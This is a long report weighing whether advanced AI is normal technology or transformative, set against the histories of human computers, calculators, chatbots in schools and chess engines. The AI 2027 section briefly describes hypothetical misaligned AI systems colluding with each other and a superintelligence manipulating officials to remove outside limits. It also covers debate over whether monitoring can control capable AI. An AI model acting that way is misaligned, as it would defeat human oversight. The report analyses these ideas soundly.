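# Is advanced AI a societal upheaval or one more powerful tool? The evidence from calculators, chess, mathematics, language and coding

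## What the two sides claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work people do with their minds. Machines have overtaken people at such work one skill at a time. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) have been too strong for the best human players for about twenty years. The recent gains are in mathematics, language and computer code. Most come from language models, which are neural networks (layered statistical programs that learn from examples) that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

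A chess engine is superhuman only in the sense that it plays chess better than the best human. For centuries people treated chess as a test of intellect, yet daily life outside chess hardly changed when the machines won, because nobody's rent, schooling or government depended on who played best. Mathematics, language and code may be different. One possible reason is that people use language and code in almost every institution, while skill at chess is useful only in chess. But people would also have to reorganise much of the work in those institutions before a machine with such a skill made much difference to them, which takes time.

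### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for slow reorganisation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe today's AI as a tool, and argue that picturing it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that those effects will be large and will take decades. They recommend that people treat AI as something they can keep control of without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

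Narayanan and Kapoor count as normal even electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. A reader can therefore expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and still hold the normal technology view. After many people took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean "nothing much will happen", Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They place their own expectations about work toward the aggressive end of economists' forecasts. They also don't think normal technologies are predictable. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, they note, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had forecast did not happen.

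Narayanan and Kapoor base their position on a causal chain. They use *invention* for a new method, such as the language model, and *innovation* for a product built with it, such as a program that drafts contracts. Adoption comes next, when a law firm decides to use the program. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, takes longer than that decision because the firm has to change who checks the drafts and how it bills, and courts and insurers may have to change their rules. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and that both benefits and harms arise at the later stages, when people use AI.

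Their slow timetable therefore does not require AI to stop improving. When the language model GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to join their side because of it, or to leave if a breakthrough came the next day. That is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test. They admit that the thesis looks almost tautological to anyone who already shares their view of cause and effect. It is more than a tautology because it also claims that many of the limits on AI lie outside the machine, in laws, institutions and habits, so a machine could not remove them by improving its own design.

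Narayanan and Kapoor also insist on the difference between a tool and an agent, but "agent" has two meanings. Engineers call a system an AI agent when a language model works through many steps with tools, such as a code editor or a browser, to reach a goal that a person has set. In the argument about AI's future, the word often means a being with aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept agents in the first sense. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an advanced world in which controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. They do not mind if a user finds it handy to think of a particular system as an intern or a tutor, but they object to planning a society around a separate species of machine.

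The dispute with the other side is thus about speed, control and kind. Nobody in it thinks that AI is unimportant.

### The transformative view

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the coming years might go, two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It became the best-known statement of the transformative view, which holds that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because it can replace or exceed human thought in general. Alexander later wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which the group, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor.

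Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, drives the scenario. Alexander and his colleagues expect this process to begin within two to ten years of writing, and to end with machines so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do no longer apply. The users who matter most in their scenario are the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military. In the worst branch, the United States and China each rely on AI systems to defend them against the other, but both systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the two systems make a deal with each other. In a better branch, a mediocre system for controlling AI gives humanity enough time to muddle through.

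Alexander first disputes the normal technology view's claim that AI will be adopted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still prefer decades-old statistical methods to modern AI, partly because errors are dangerous. One commercial tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of the cases. The AI Futures Project replies that such institutions are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. No hospital board had to approve ChatGPT before doctors could use it, and Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

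Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to a product, or trying it, is not diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is large for two figures about the same profession at about the same time. Different questions probably explain much of it, since "clinical decisions" can cover anything from a drug dose to a diagnosis. Neither figure shows how much doctors rely on the answers. Hospitals are also only partly relevant to AI 2027, whose story centers on companies that face few rules and know AI better than anyone. Military AI is central to that story too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expressly left it out of their essay.

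The two sides also disagree about how fast machines can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He infers that the limit is how much today's AI learns from a given amount of experience, and he sees no reason why that should stay fixed. That inference is weaker than it looks. One reader commented under the AI Futures Project post that a learner driver may be connecting abilities that evolution had already built, which a machine would have to acquire from nothing. Even a machine that learned from very few examples would still need permission to test a drug or an economic policy on people.

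Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They argue that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Alexander compares this to a proof that no machine can be larger than a human being. People could disagree about whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person, he argues, but not about whether a jumbo jet is. He adds that people keep breaking human records, so there is no reason to assume the current champion has reached the limit of what is possible.

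Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses their point, because they never tied human ability to biology. In their view, people are capable because they master tools, including AI, so better AI makes people more capable too. They also think few real tasks reward sheer computation as chess does. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing AI with different opponents. A machine may beat every unaided person at a task and still add little to a trained team with good software. Alexander's falling records are mainly evidence about the comparison with unaided people.

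The two sides disagree most about control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can control AI without first making its goals match human ones, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They would use audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system may access. Alexander accepts these measures for machines of roughly human ability but expects them to fail against much more capable ones, much as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined spy agency.

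His argument therefore depends on whether such machines will arrive, and the underlying disagreement is over whether limits outside the machine would hold. Narayanan and Kapoor treat regulation and slow institutions as barriers that better engineering cannot remove. In AI 2027, a superintelligent system removes them by influencing the officials who maintain them. Neither side can cite a real case because no such system exists, though Narayanan and Kapoor grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement comes about.

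Alexander also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Alexander answers with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some commentators thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China. One example does not show how often such worries are justified, and he concedes that other scares came to nothing. But he is still right that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as though it were absent.

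Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because, they said, the two sides would only talk past each other. They doubt that a middle position is coherent, since each side has a different explanation of how technology causes social change. The two sides differ less on policy. The AI Futures Project counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", and both groups want transparency rules for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting.

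### AI as a social technology

Some scholars think both camps start from the wrong comparison. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that language models most closely resemble markets, bureaucracies and democracy. They call these social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. The essay builds on their work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, in which the four call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

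Bureaucracies, prices and language models all compress information. No official can know a million citizens, so a bureaucracy reduces them to categories and statistics. A price sums up more facts about production than any buyer could collect. Farrell and Shalizi take the idea from Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI research and the study of organisations, who argued that people build institutions to handle a world too complex for any one mind. A language model compresses an enormous body of writing into a form that anyone can question in ordinary words. In this account, its user is dealing with the thousands of people who wrote the text, although it feels like a conversation with a machine.

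Compression loses detail unevenly. A statistical model achieves good average performance partly by doing worse on rare cases, so people whose circumstances are unusual, or who seldom appear in the training text, get poorer answers and may not be warned. Bureaucracies have always treated unusual people in much the same way. Farrell and Shalizi therefore ask who gains and who loses power when an office replaces one way of summarising people with another. Answering that question doesn't require a forecast of superintelligence, and it can reveal large changes that counting jobs would miss.

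Their comparison fits a model that answers questions better than an AI agent carrying out a long series of actions. Markets and bureaucracies have also upended whole societies, so calling AI a "social technology" doesn't imply that it is harmless. Farrell and Shalizi make this point by arguing that the Singularity, the moment of runaway change that technologists predict, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Farrell also compared AI 2027 with the normal technology essay in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a keynote address to Italian political scientists.

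### How much of the dispute is philosophy

Both sides are looking at the same machines, so their disagreement may come from something else. Fisher and Severini (2025) argued this in *Making AI Inevitable*, some months before the two rival texts appeared. They sort the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change the condition of society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and find that both camps rely on beliefs about history that no experiment can confirm.

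As early as 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth and then a plateau, but he claims that each new technology starts a steeper curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis thinks overall progress follows one large S-curve that will flatten. But when Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption in 2005, he expected it to settle at about 72%, and in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

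Fisher and Severini reduce the disagreement to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would anyone recognise it? Over what span of time do predictions make sense? Will new ideas outpace bottlenecks, the parts of a process that have not sped up and so hold back the whole? If they do, growth becomes self-reinforcing; if bottlenecks dominate, progress stagnates; and if the two keep pace, progress continues at a steady rate. Fisher and Severini think that the transformationalists have more to prove, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. They add that governments and companies that believe transformative AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which may make it inevitable.

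In a later exchange, AI Futures Project members complain that Narayanan and Kapoor will not say when their forecast stops applying. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already share their opponents' way of thinking. No benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) will resolve this disagreement, because it is about time frames.

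But Fisher and Severini's argument covers less of the dispute than they suggest. Alexander's case depends on AI speeding up AI research for some years, not on a law of history that runs from the Big Bang to the computer. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up that research, and they can also measure how many doctors use chatbots and what for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain that the two sides disagree about things anyone could observe today, and ask for better measurement of the present before more prediction.

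### Four measures of upheaval

"Upheaval" is too vague a term to measure. A technology can transform a profession's daily routine without eliminating any jobs, or take away a craft's prestige while output rises. This report therefore compares calculators, chess, mathematics, language and coding on four separate measures.

*Jobs and output.* A job consists of many tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them may leave the worker busier with the rest. People often mistake the loss of a task for the loss of a job. Radiology is the standard example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that AI would displace radiologists. According to Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. One rich hospital is weak evidence about a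 whole economy, and the share of tasks left to workers can shrink. According to the post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself expects AI to take over increasingly large portions of human occupations.

*Authority over the work* concerns who decides, who checks, and whose word other people accept. A doctor who asks a language model to look for mistakes in a treatment plan keeps the final say. A patient who skips the doctor and follows the model gives the final say to the model, even if the number of doctors stays the same. Farrell and Shalizi's question about power belongs here.

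Economic statistics do not measure what an activity means to the people who do it. Someone who has spent twenty years learning to translate poetry or prove theorems might keep their job, salary and final say over the work, yet feel that the skill is no longer worth the time it took to learn. Alternatively, people might go on valuing an activity for its own sake long after a machine does it better.

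*Whether people stay in control.* Authority can pass from experts to managers or customers while people as a group remain fully in charge. They lose control only if nobody can direct the machine, correct it or switch it off any longer. AI 2027 warns of this outcome above all, while Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary means can prevent it. Superhuman skill alone does not cause it, since even the strongest chess engine stops playing when somebody closes the program.

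## Calculators: a superhuman skill that became routine

### The people called computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did arithmetic for a living. In *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, the historian David Alan Grier (2001) traces the trade back to 1758, when the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends spent nearly five months calculating when Halley's comet would return, and were off by 31 days.

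Larger calculations needed more people and a way to divide the work. After the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce nineteen volumes of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians broke the calculations down into additions and subtractions. About eighty computers, most of them former servants of the aristocracy, did the sums, and the work still took nearly six years.

The largest computing office, the Mathematical Tables Project, opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. It grew to about 450 people, according to *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards agency NIST. Gertrude Blanch, its chief mathematician, turned each calculation into worksheets. Most of the staff only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black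 and negative ones in red. If a sum mixed the two colours, they passed the sheet to another group.

Blanch also needed a way to find mistakes. Repeating the work was not enough, because people who use the same method tend to make the same errors. *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America, describes how she had the computers subtract each number in a table from the next, then do the same with the results, and so on. In a table of squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25), the differences are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the differences between those are always 2. If somebody had written 17 instead of 16, the last row would have been 2, 3, 0, which would have shown a checker where to look.

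Desk calculators were already common by then, but the project's workers did most of their sums with pencil and paper. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, says this was because a relief project had to employ as many people as possible.

Other employers did give their computers machines. The Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, later part of NASA, set up a pool of five women computers in 1935. Langley had 75 by 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946, according to *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012). The women read wind tunnel pressure measurements off photographic film, ran the calculations and plotted the results, which engineers had once done themselves. Langley's managers estimated that a computer did more in a morning than an engineer could finish in a day. Most of the women had degrees. A junior computer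 earned $1,440 a year in the 1940s, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600.

Langley's desk calculators could multiply and take square roots, but the laboratory kept hiring human computers because somebody still had to read each line of the worksheet, key in the numbers, and write down the answer for the next step. The electronic computer ended the occupation because it could work through the whole worksheet without a person at each step.

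Grier puts the turning point at around 1952, when two of the biggest remaining computing groups finished building electronic machines. Their staff then operated the machines or checked programs by redoing the calculations. At Langley, NASA abolished the segregated office of Black women computers in 1958. Its head, Dorothy Vaughan, and many of her colleagues joined a new division that worked with electronic computers, and she became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN. But she lost her management post and, according to NASA's *Dorothy Vaughan* (2016), sought another but never received one.

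Vaughan and her colleagues were graduates at a growing laboratory, so their careers are a poor guide to what happened to everyone else. In *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, Rankin stresses the skills and work history that the New York staff could take to later employers, but she does not say how many found work that way.

Human computers had little prestige to lose to machines. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert had dismissed Clairaut's comet calculation as "more laborious than deep". According to *Before computers, there were these humans*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book on human computers, one scientist measured computing time in "girl hours".

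### How far ahead the machines are

Machines are now far better than people at arithmetic. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. The school method is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives a million small products, and then add them up. At one product a second for eight hours a day, the products alone would take a person about 35 working days, and the result would almost certainly contain mistakes. The processor in a cheap smartphone can do more multiplications of this size in one second than a person could do in a lifetime.

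Newman points out that even the best chess engines don't outperform people by as much as calculators do. If society changed in proportion to how far machines outperformed people, calculators would have caused the greatest upheaval of all. Arithmetic also had many more uses than chess, since shops, banks, tax offices and armies all depended on it. So the widespread use of language and code does not by itself show that machines with those skills will transform society. Their effect also depends on how much of the surrounding work they take over, and the history of office work gives some idea of this.

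### Clerks, accountants and the spreadsheet

When American companies began installing electronic computers in their offices in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that many clerks would lose their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revisited those forecasts in *Technological change and employment* (1987) and concluded that employers had generally laid off relatively few people because of new technology.

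The Bureau's *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) followed about 2,800 people whose work was directly affected by new computers at 20 large offices. A year after installation, the offices had laid off only nine of them. About a third had moved to other positions, and close to a sixth had resigned, retired, died or gone on leave. Employment in the affected units had nevertheless fallen by about a quarter, mostly because the offices did not fill vacancies. Much of the loss therefore fell on people they never hired, who do not appear in layoff counts.

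Only 52 of the 915 people in the new computer jobs came from the units that the computers had affected. The typical recruit for programming and planning was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. Weinberg credits the good outcome to job security policies, high staff turnover, a growing workload and a period of prosperity. Installing a computer took nearly three years on average, which gave managers time to plan. Total employment still rose by 7% between 1953 and 1957 at the 17 offices with available figures, but clerical employment nationwide rose by 15%. That gap is only weak evidence that computers slowed hiring, because large offices may have differed from the rest in other ways.

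When a price changed on a paper ledger, a clerk had to recalculate every total that depended on it. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc, which went on sale in 1979, did this on a personal computer in moments. In 2015 the American radio programme Planet Money found that there were about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants.

A plausible explanation is that cheaper calculation made people want more of it. A manager who would never have paid for twenty versions of a budget could now ask for them, and somebody had to decide which versions were worth making and what they meant. The employment figures fit this explanation but cannot prove it. Payroll programs and databases spread over the same years, the economy grew, and companies might have hired more accountants anyway. The totals also do not track individuals, so a clerk who lost a job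 in 1985 was not necessarily the accountant who found one in 1995. Weinberg's 52 out of 915 suggests that such moves may have been rare.

### The dispute over calculators in schools

In schools, people worried less about jobs than about learning. When cheap pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s, many teachers and parents feared that children who used them would never master arithmetic. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article in a Canadian journal for mathematics teachers, listed this first among mistaken beliefs about calculators, saying people thought pupils would not learn "the basics" and achievement would decline. The article also quotes an observer who found it curious that many of the doubters did not object to putting a microcomputer in every elementary classroom.

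By then there was plenty of research. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 studies, most of which compared classes taught with and without calculators. The calculator classes did better at computation, especially when they could also use calculators in the test, but the review found little benefit for their grasp of concepts. Pupils could be expected to calculate better with a calculator in hand, but the critics wanted to know how they would do once the teacher took it away.

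Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, addressed this with meta-analysis, a then-new method that converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published their results, covering 79 research reports, in 1986. In almost every grade, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils tended to improve them. About half of the studies found no significant difference in achievement.

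The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. American schools commonly expect children to master their multiplication tables that year, so it makes sense that calculators would do the most harm then. But this was one bad result among many grades, and it could also have been due to chance.

Dessart later supervised a second meta-analysis, Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), which combined 53 studies. Ellington published a version with 54 studies in 2003. Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that using them had held pupils back.

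The critics' worst fear was therefore wrong, at least for the kind of teaching that researchers studied, which generally added calculators to lessons where children still learned to calculate by hand. The results are much weaker evidence about children who never learn to calculate without one. Many of the studies also compared whole classes, which can differ in their teachers and in other ways besides calculator use.

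### Is ChatGPT a calculator for words?

People often call ChatGPT a calculator for words. The comparison implies that schools will adapt to chatbots as they did to calculators, with some early panic but little lasting harm.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic and the pupils then practised problems. Some classes had only their books and notes, others could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group could use GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than the answer. Afterwards everyone took an exam without any help.

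During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils without a chatbot, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without a chatbot, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

Bastani and colleagues found that many GPT Base users had simply asked for the answer. A pupil using a calculator for a word problem about two trains still has to work out which numbers to divide, which is most of what the lesson is meant to teach. With a chatbot, the pupil can enter the whole problem as it appears in the textbook.

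The experiment covered only four sessions at one school, so it cannot show what years of chatbot use would do. The harm also depended on the chatbot's design. In a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully built AI tutor as from an active class on the same material, and in less time. Their tutor also guided students through a problem one step at a time. Both experiments tested students soon after they studied the material, so neither shows how much students remember months later.

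Chatbots once differed from calculators in a more basic way, because they got arithmetic wrong. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, a researcher reported that GPT-4o struggled to multiply even four-digit numbers, and that its successor o1 had trouble beyond nine digits. The best models have largely overcome this weakness. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, gave 67 models seven multiplications five times each, the hardest with two nine-digit numbers. As of a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had answered all 35 correctly, although another newer model, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, got only 10 right.

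A more accurate chatbot is more useful to someone checking a finished solution, but it may also make copying more tempting, since the answer is more likely to earn full marks. The GPT-4 model in the Turkish experiment was wrong on about half of the problems, so some of the damage may have come from its errors. A newer model would not repeat those errors, but pupils who relied on it to solve the problems would still miss the practice.

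### One step or the whole worksheet

The calculator fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool almost perfectly. It does one fixed step in work that a person has planned. Hardly anyone would trust a colleague's mental arithmetic over a calculator's, so people have given up some authority in that narrow sense. But they still control the work, since the accountant chooses which figures to add and answers for the budget.

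A supporter of the transformative view can reply that the pocket calculator is too narrow an example, because it is a small part of electronic computing, which began with similar calculations. Weinberg recounts that the first electronic computers calculated artillery tables and did engineering work, and that the US government then used one to process the 1950 census. By early 1959 there were about 2,000 computers in business, science and government. Later machines made possible the internet and most of the ways people now pay, communicate and keep records. An observer in 1950 who considered only what would happen to the human computers would have missed nearly all of these changes.

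That reply is right about the size of the change, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be as large as electricity's. The history supports their view on speed, since computing also took decades to spread and each early office needed years to reorganise around its machine.

The comparison with AI is weakest in planning. In Blanch's office, 450 people did arithmetic while a dozen mathematicians decided what arithmetic to do. The machines replaced the 450 first. The mathematician John von Neumann thought the mathematicians would be hard to replace, according to MAA, and Blanch later held a senior research post with the US Air Force. A user can now give a language model an equation and have it choose a method, write the program and run it. Blanch and the other mathematicians used to do that part of the work, and a calculator cannot do any of it.

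## Chess: what happened after machines became unbeatable

### What people expected of a chess machine

Chess players had far more prestige to lose to machines than human computers did. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were among the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The sociologist Fabian Anicker recalls this hope in *When machines take over* (2025), a study of what happened to professional chess.

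Chess was also a convenient problem. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1950 that its rules and goal are exact and that it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. A game against a person would clearly show how good the machine was.

In August 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was earning £895 a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Two more researchers joined later and Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250. One of the two, Seymour Papert, was so sure of the machines that he first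 offered to bet on five years instead of ten.

Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. He checked for tricks a few moves deep and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to find. He won a second bet about five years later. But in 1989 he lost 4–0, the score he had predicted, to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

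Garry Kasparov, who became world champion in 1985, had even more reason for confidence. That year he played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster (the highest rank of player) before 2000, he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*). Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In a 1989 interview, reprinted by the chess historian Edward Winter, the questioner brought up Larsen's defeat, but Kasparov still declared, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

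Specialists were less certain. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

By 1990, three of Deep Thought's builders had joined IBM, where the project led to Deep Blue. That year, Hsu and colleagues explained the basic method, which is to search through possible sequences of moves and use a formula to score the position at the end of each.

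Deep Blue's search listed its own legal moves, then every reply to each, then its answers to those replies, and so on. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so looking two half-moves ahead (one by each side) means examining 38 × 38 = 1,444 positions, and looking six ahead means about 3 billion. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using 480 special chips. In three minutes that comes to 36 billion positions, too few to cover seven half-moves.

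Most of that work is unnecessary, though. Suppose the machine has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies would win its queen. It can drop the second move without examining any other reply, because a sensible opponent would choose that reply or a stronger one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the growth at each half-move from a factor of about 38 to about six, so the machine can look some 13 half-moves ahead by examining the same 36 billion positions.

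A search of 13 half-moves seldom reaches checkmate, so the machine needed a way to judge unfinished games. Its evaluation function added up points for the pieces on each side, then adjusted the total for features such as pawns that protect one another or a rook on an open line. Deep Thought had about 120 adjustable weights that determined how much each feature counted. Its builders chose all the features themselves but set many of the weights automatically, by finding the values that best matched the moves in 900 master games.

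After scoring every final position, the machine worked backwards through the tree. It assumed the reply that was worst for itself at each of its opponent's turns and chose the best available move at each of its own. This left one move at the start of the tree, which the operator played on the board.

A chess program that always searches to the same depth can make serious errors. If the search ends just after the program has taken a knight, the score will include the extra knight even if the opponent can recapture on the next move. Deep Thought therefore kept searching until exchanges of pieces were finished. It also searched further wherever one side had only one good reply. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) count such extensions among the reasons for Deep Blue's success, along with its chips, its complex evaluation function and its database of grandmaster games.

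### Was it "only brute force"?

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, which an essay in Time called "species-defining", but won the match 4–2. He lost the New York rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½ (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*).

The turning point was the second game. Kasparov offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue left it alone and continued its attack. He resigned, and the next day people following on the internet showed that he could have forced a draw. He suspected that a person had helped the machine, but Hoekenga found no real evidence of this. After three draws, he mixed up the order of his opening moves in the last game and resigned after 19 moves. His defeat thus owed something to nerves. According to ChessBase's *Kasparov on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, he later went over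 the games with modern engines and came away with more respect for IBM's team and a lower opinion of both his own play and the machine's.

Many people quickly decided that Deep Blue's victory meant little. The newspaper Westword called the machine "a glorified washer-dryer". In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that it had won by "brute number-crunching force" and was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott noted that many people were rushing to say it was not really intelligent. He admitted that a year earlier he had told his students to expect many more years of human superiority at chess.

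The record is mixed on whether such critics moved the goalposts, that is, named a test for intelligence and then replaced it with a harder one once a machine passed. Before 1997, some prominent people believed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry, a passage that Davis looked up again after Deep Blue (*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). Kasparov said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays, and concluded that both were impossible.

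Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not write a sentence, so anyone who had shared Hofstadter's view had to revise it. Hofstadter did so openly. In a 1996 article carried by The Spokesman-Review, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought". He changed his test only because experience had proved the old one wrong.

McCarthy had not even changed his view. When he sent Levy a cheque in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him and was sorry that all the progress had come from brute force. The best programs were still well below master strength, so he was not making excuses for a human defeat. Seven years before the decisive match, Hsu and colleagues likewise wrote that a successful machine might prove either that engineers can model thinking or that chess does not involve thinking.

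The critics were mostly right about Deep Blue. Its victory showed that a narrow system could master a task people thought required a broad mind. "Brute force" understates the engineering, since much of the machine's strength came from leaving things out selectively, but better chess engineering would not have enabled it to do unrelated tasks such as reading a newspaper.

Some critics went further and treated Deep Blue's limits as the limits of computers in general. Westword said that computers "can't conceive of" real thought and never will. The design of one machine in 1997 could not support that claim. Language models, which came from a different line of research, now attempt everything on Kasparov's list, including the plays.

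### An evaluation that nobody wrote

For twenty years the successors of Deep Blue kept its basic design. Kasparov complained in 2010 that programmers had settled for faster versions of ideas from the 1960s and 1970s and had given up on a program that would learn chess as a person does. In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned the game, but in a different way from a person.

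DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human advice on what makes a position good. It judged positions with a neural network that started with random settings, so its first games against itself were nonsense. But each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and the program then adjusted the network so that its estimates for the positions in that game moved closer to the actual result. It repeated this over more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. As its estimates improved, it chose better moves, and its games gave it more to learn from.

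AlphaZero still searched ahead, but its network also picked out the few moves worth searching. Leela Chess Zero, an engine other programmers built on the same design, overtook the best conventional engine in 2019. According to Anicker, it calculated about a thousandth as many moves per minute as that engine.

Critics of AI had long argued that expert judgement cannot be programmed because experts cannot put it into words. At the 2024 world championship match, for example, a commentator said of some weak squares that he could not explain why they were bad, but they were ugly. Deep Blue's builders could have used that judgement only if somebody had turned it into a rule. AlphaZero needed no such rule because it learned from the results of its own games. It also found ideas that human teachers had discouraged, such as early advances of the pawns at the edge of the board, and grandmasters soon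 copied them. ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov* quotes the former champion as saying that ordinary programs reflect the prejudices of their programmers, while AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth".

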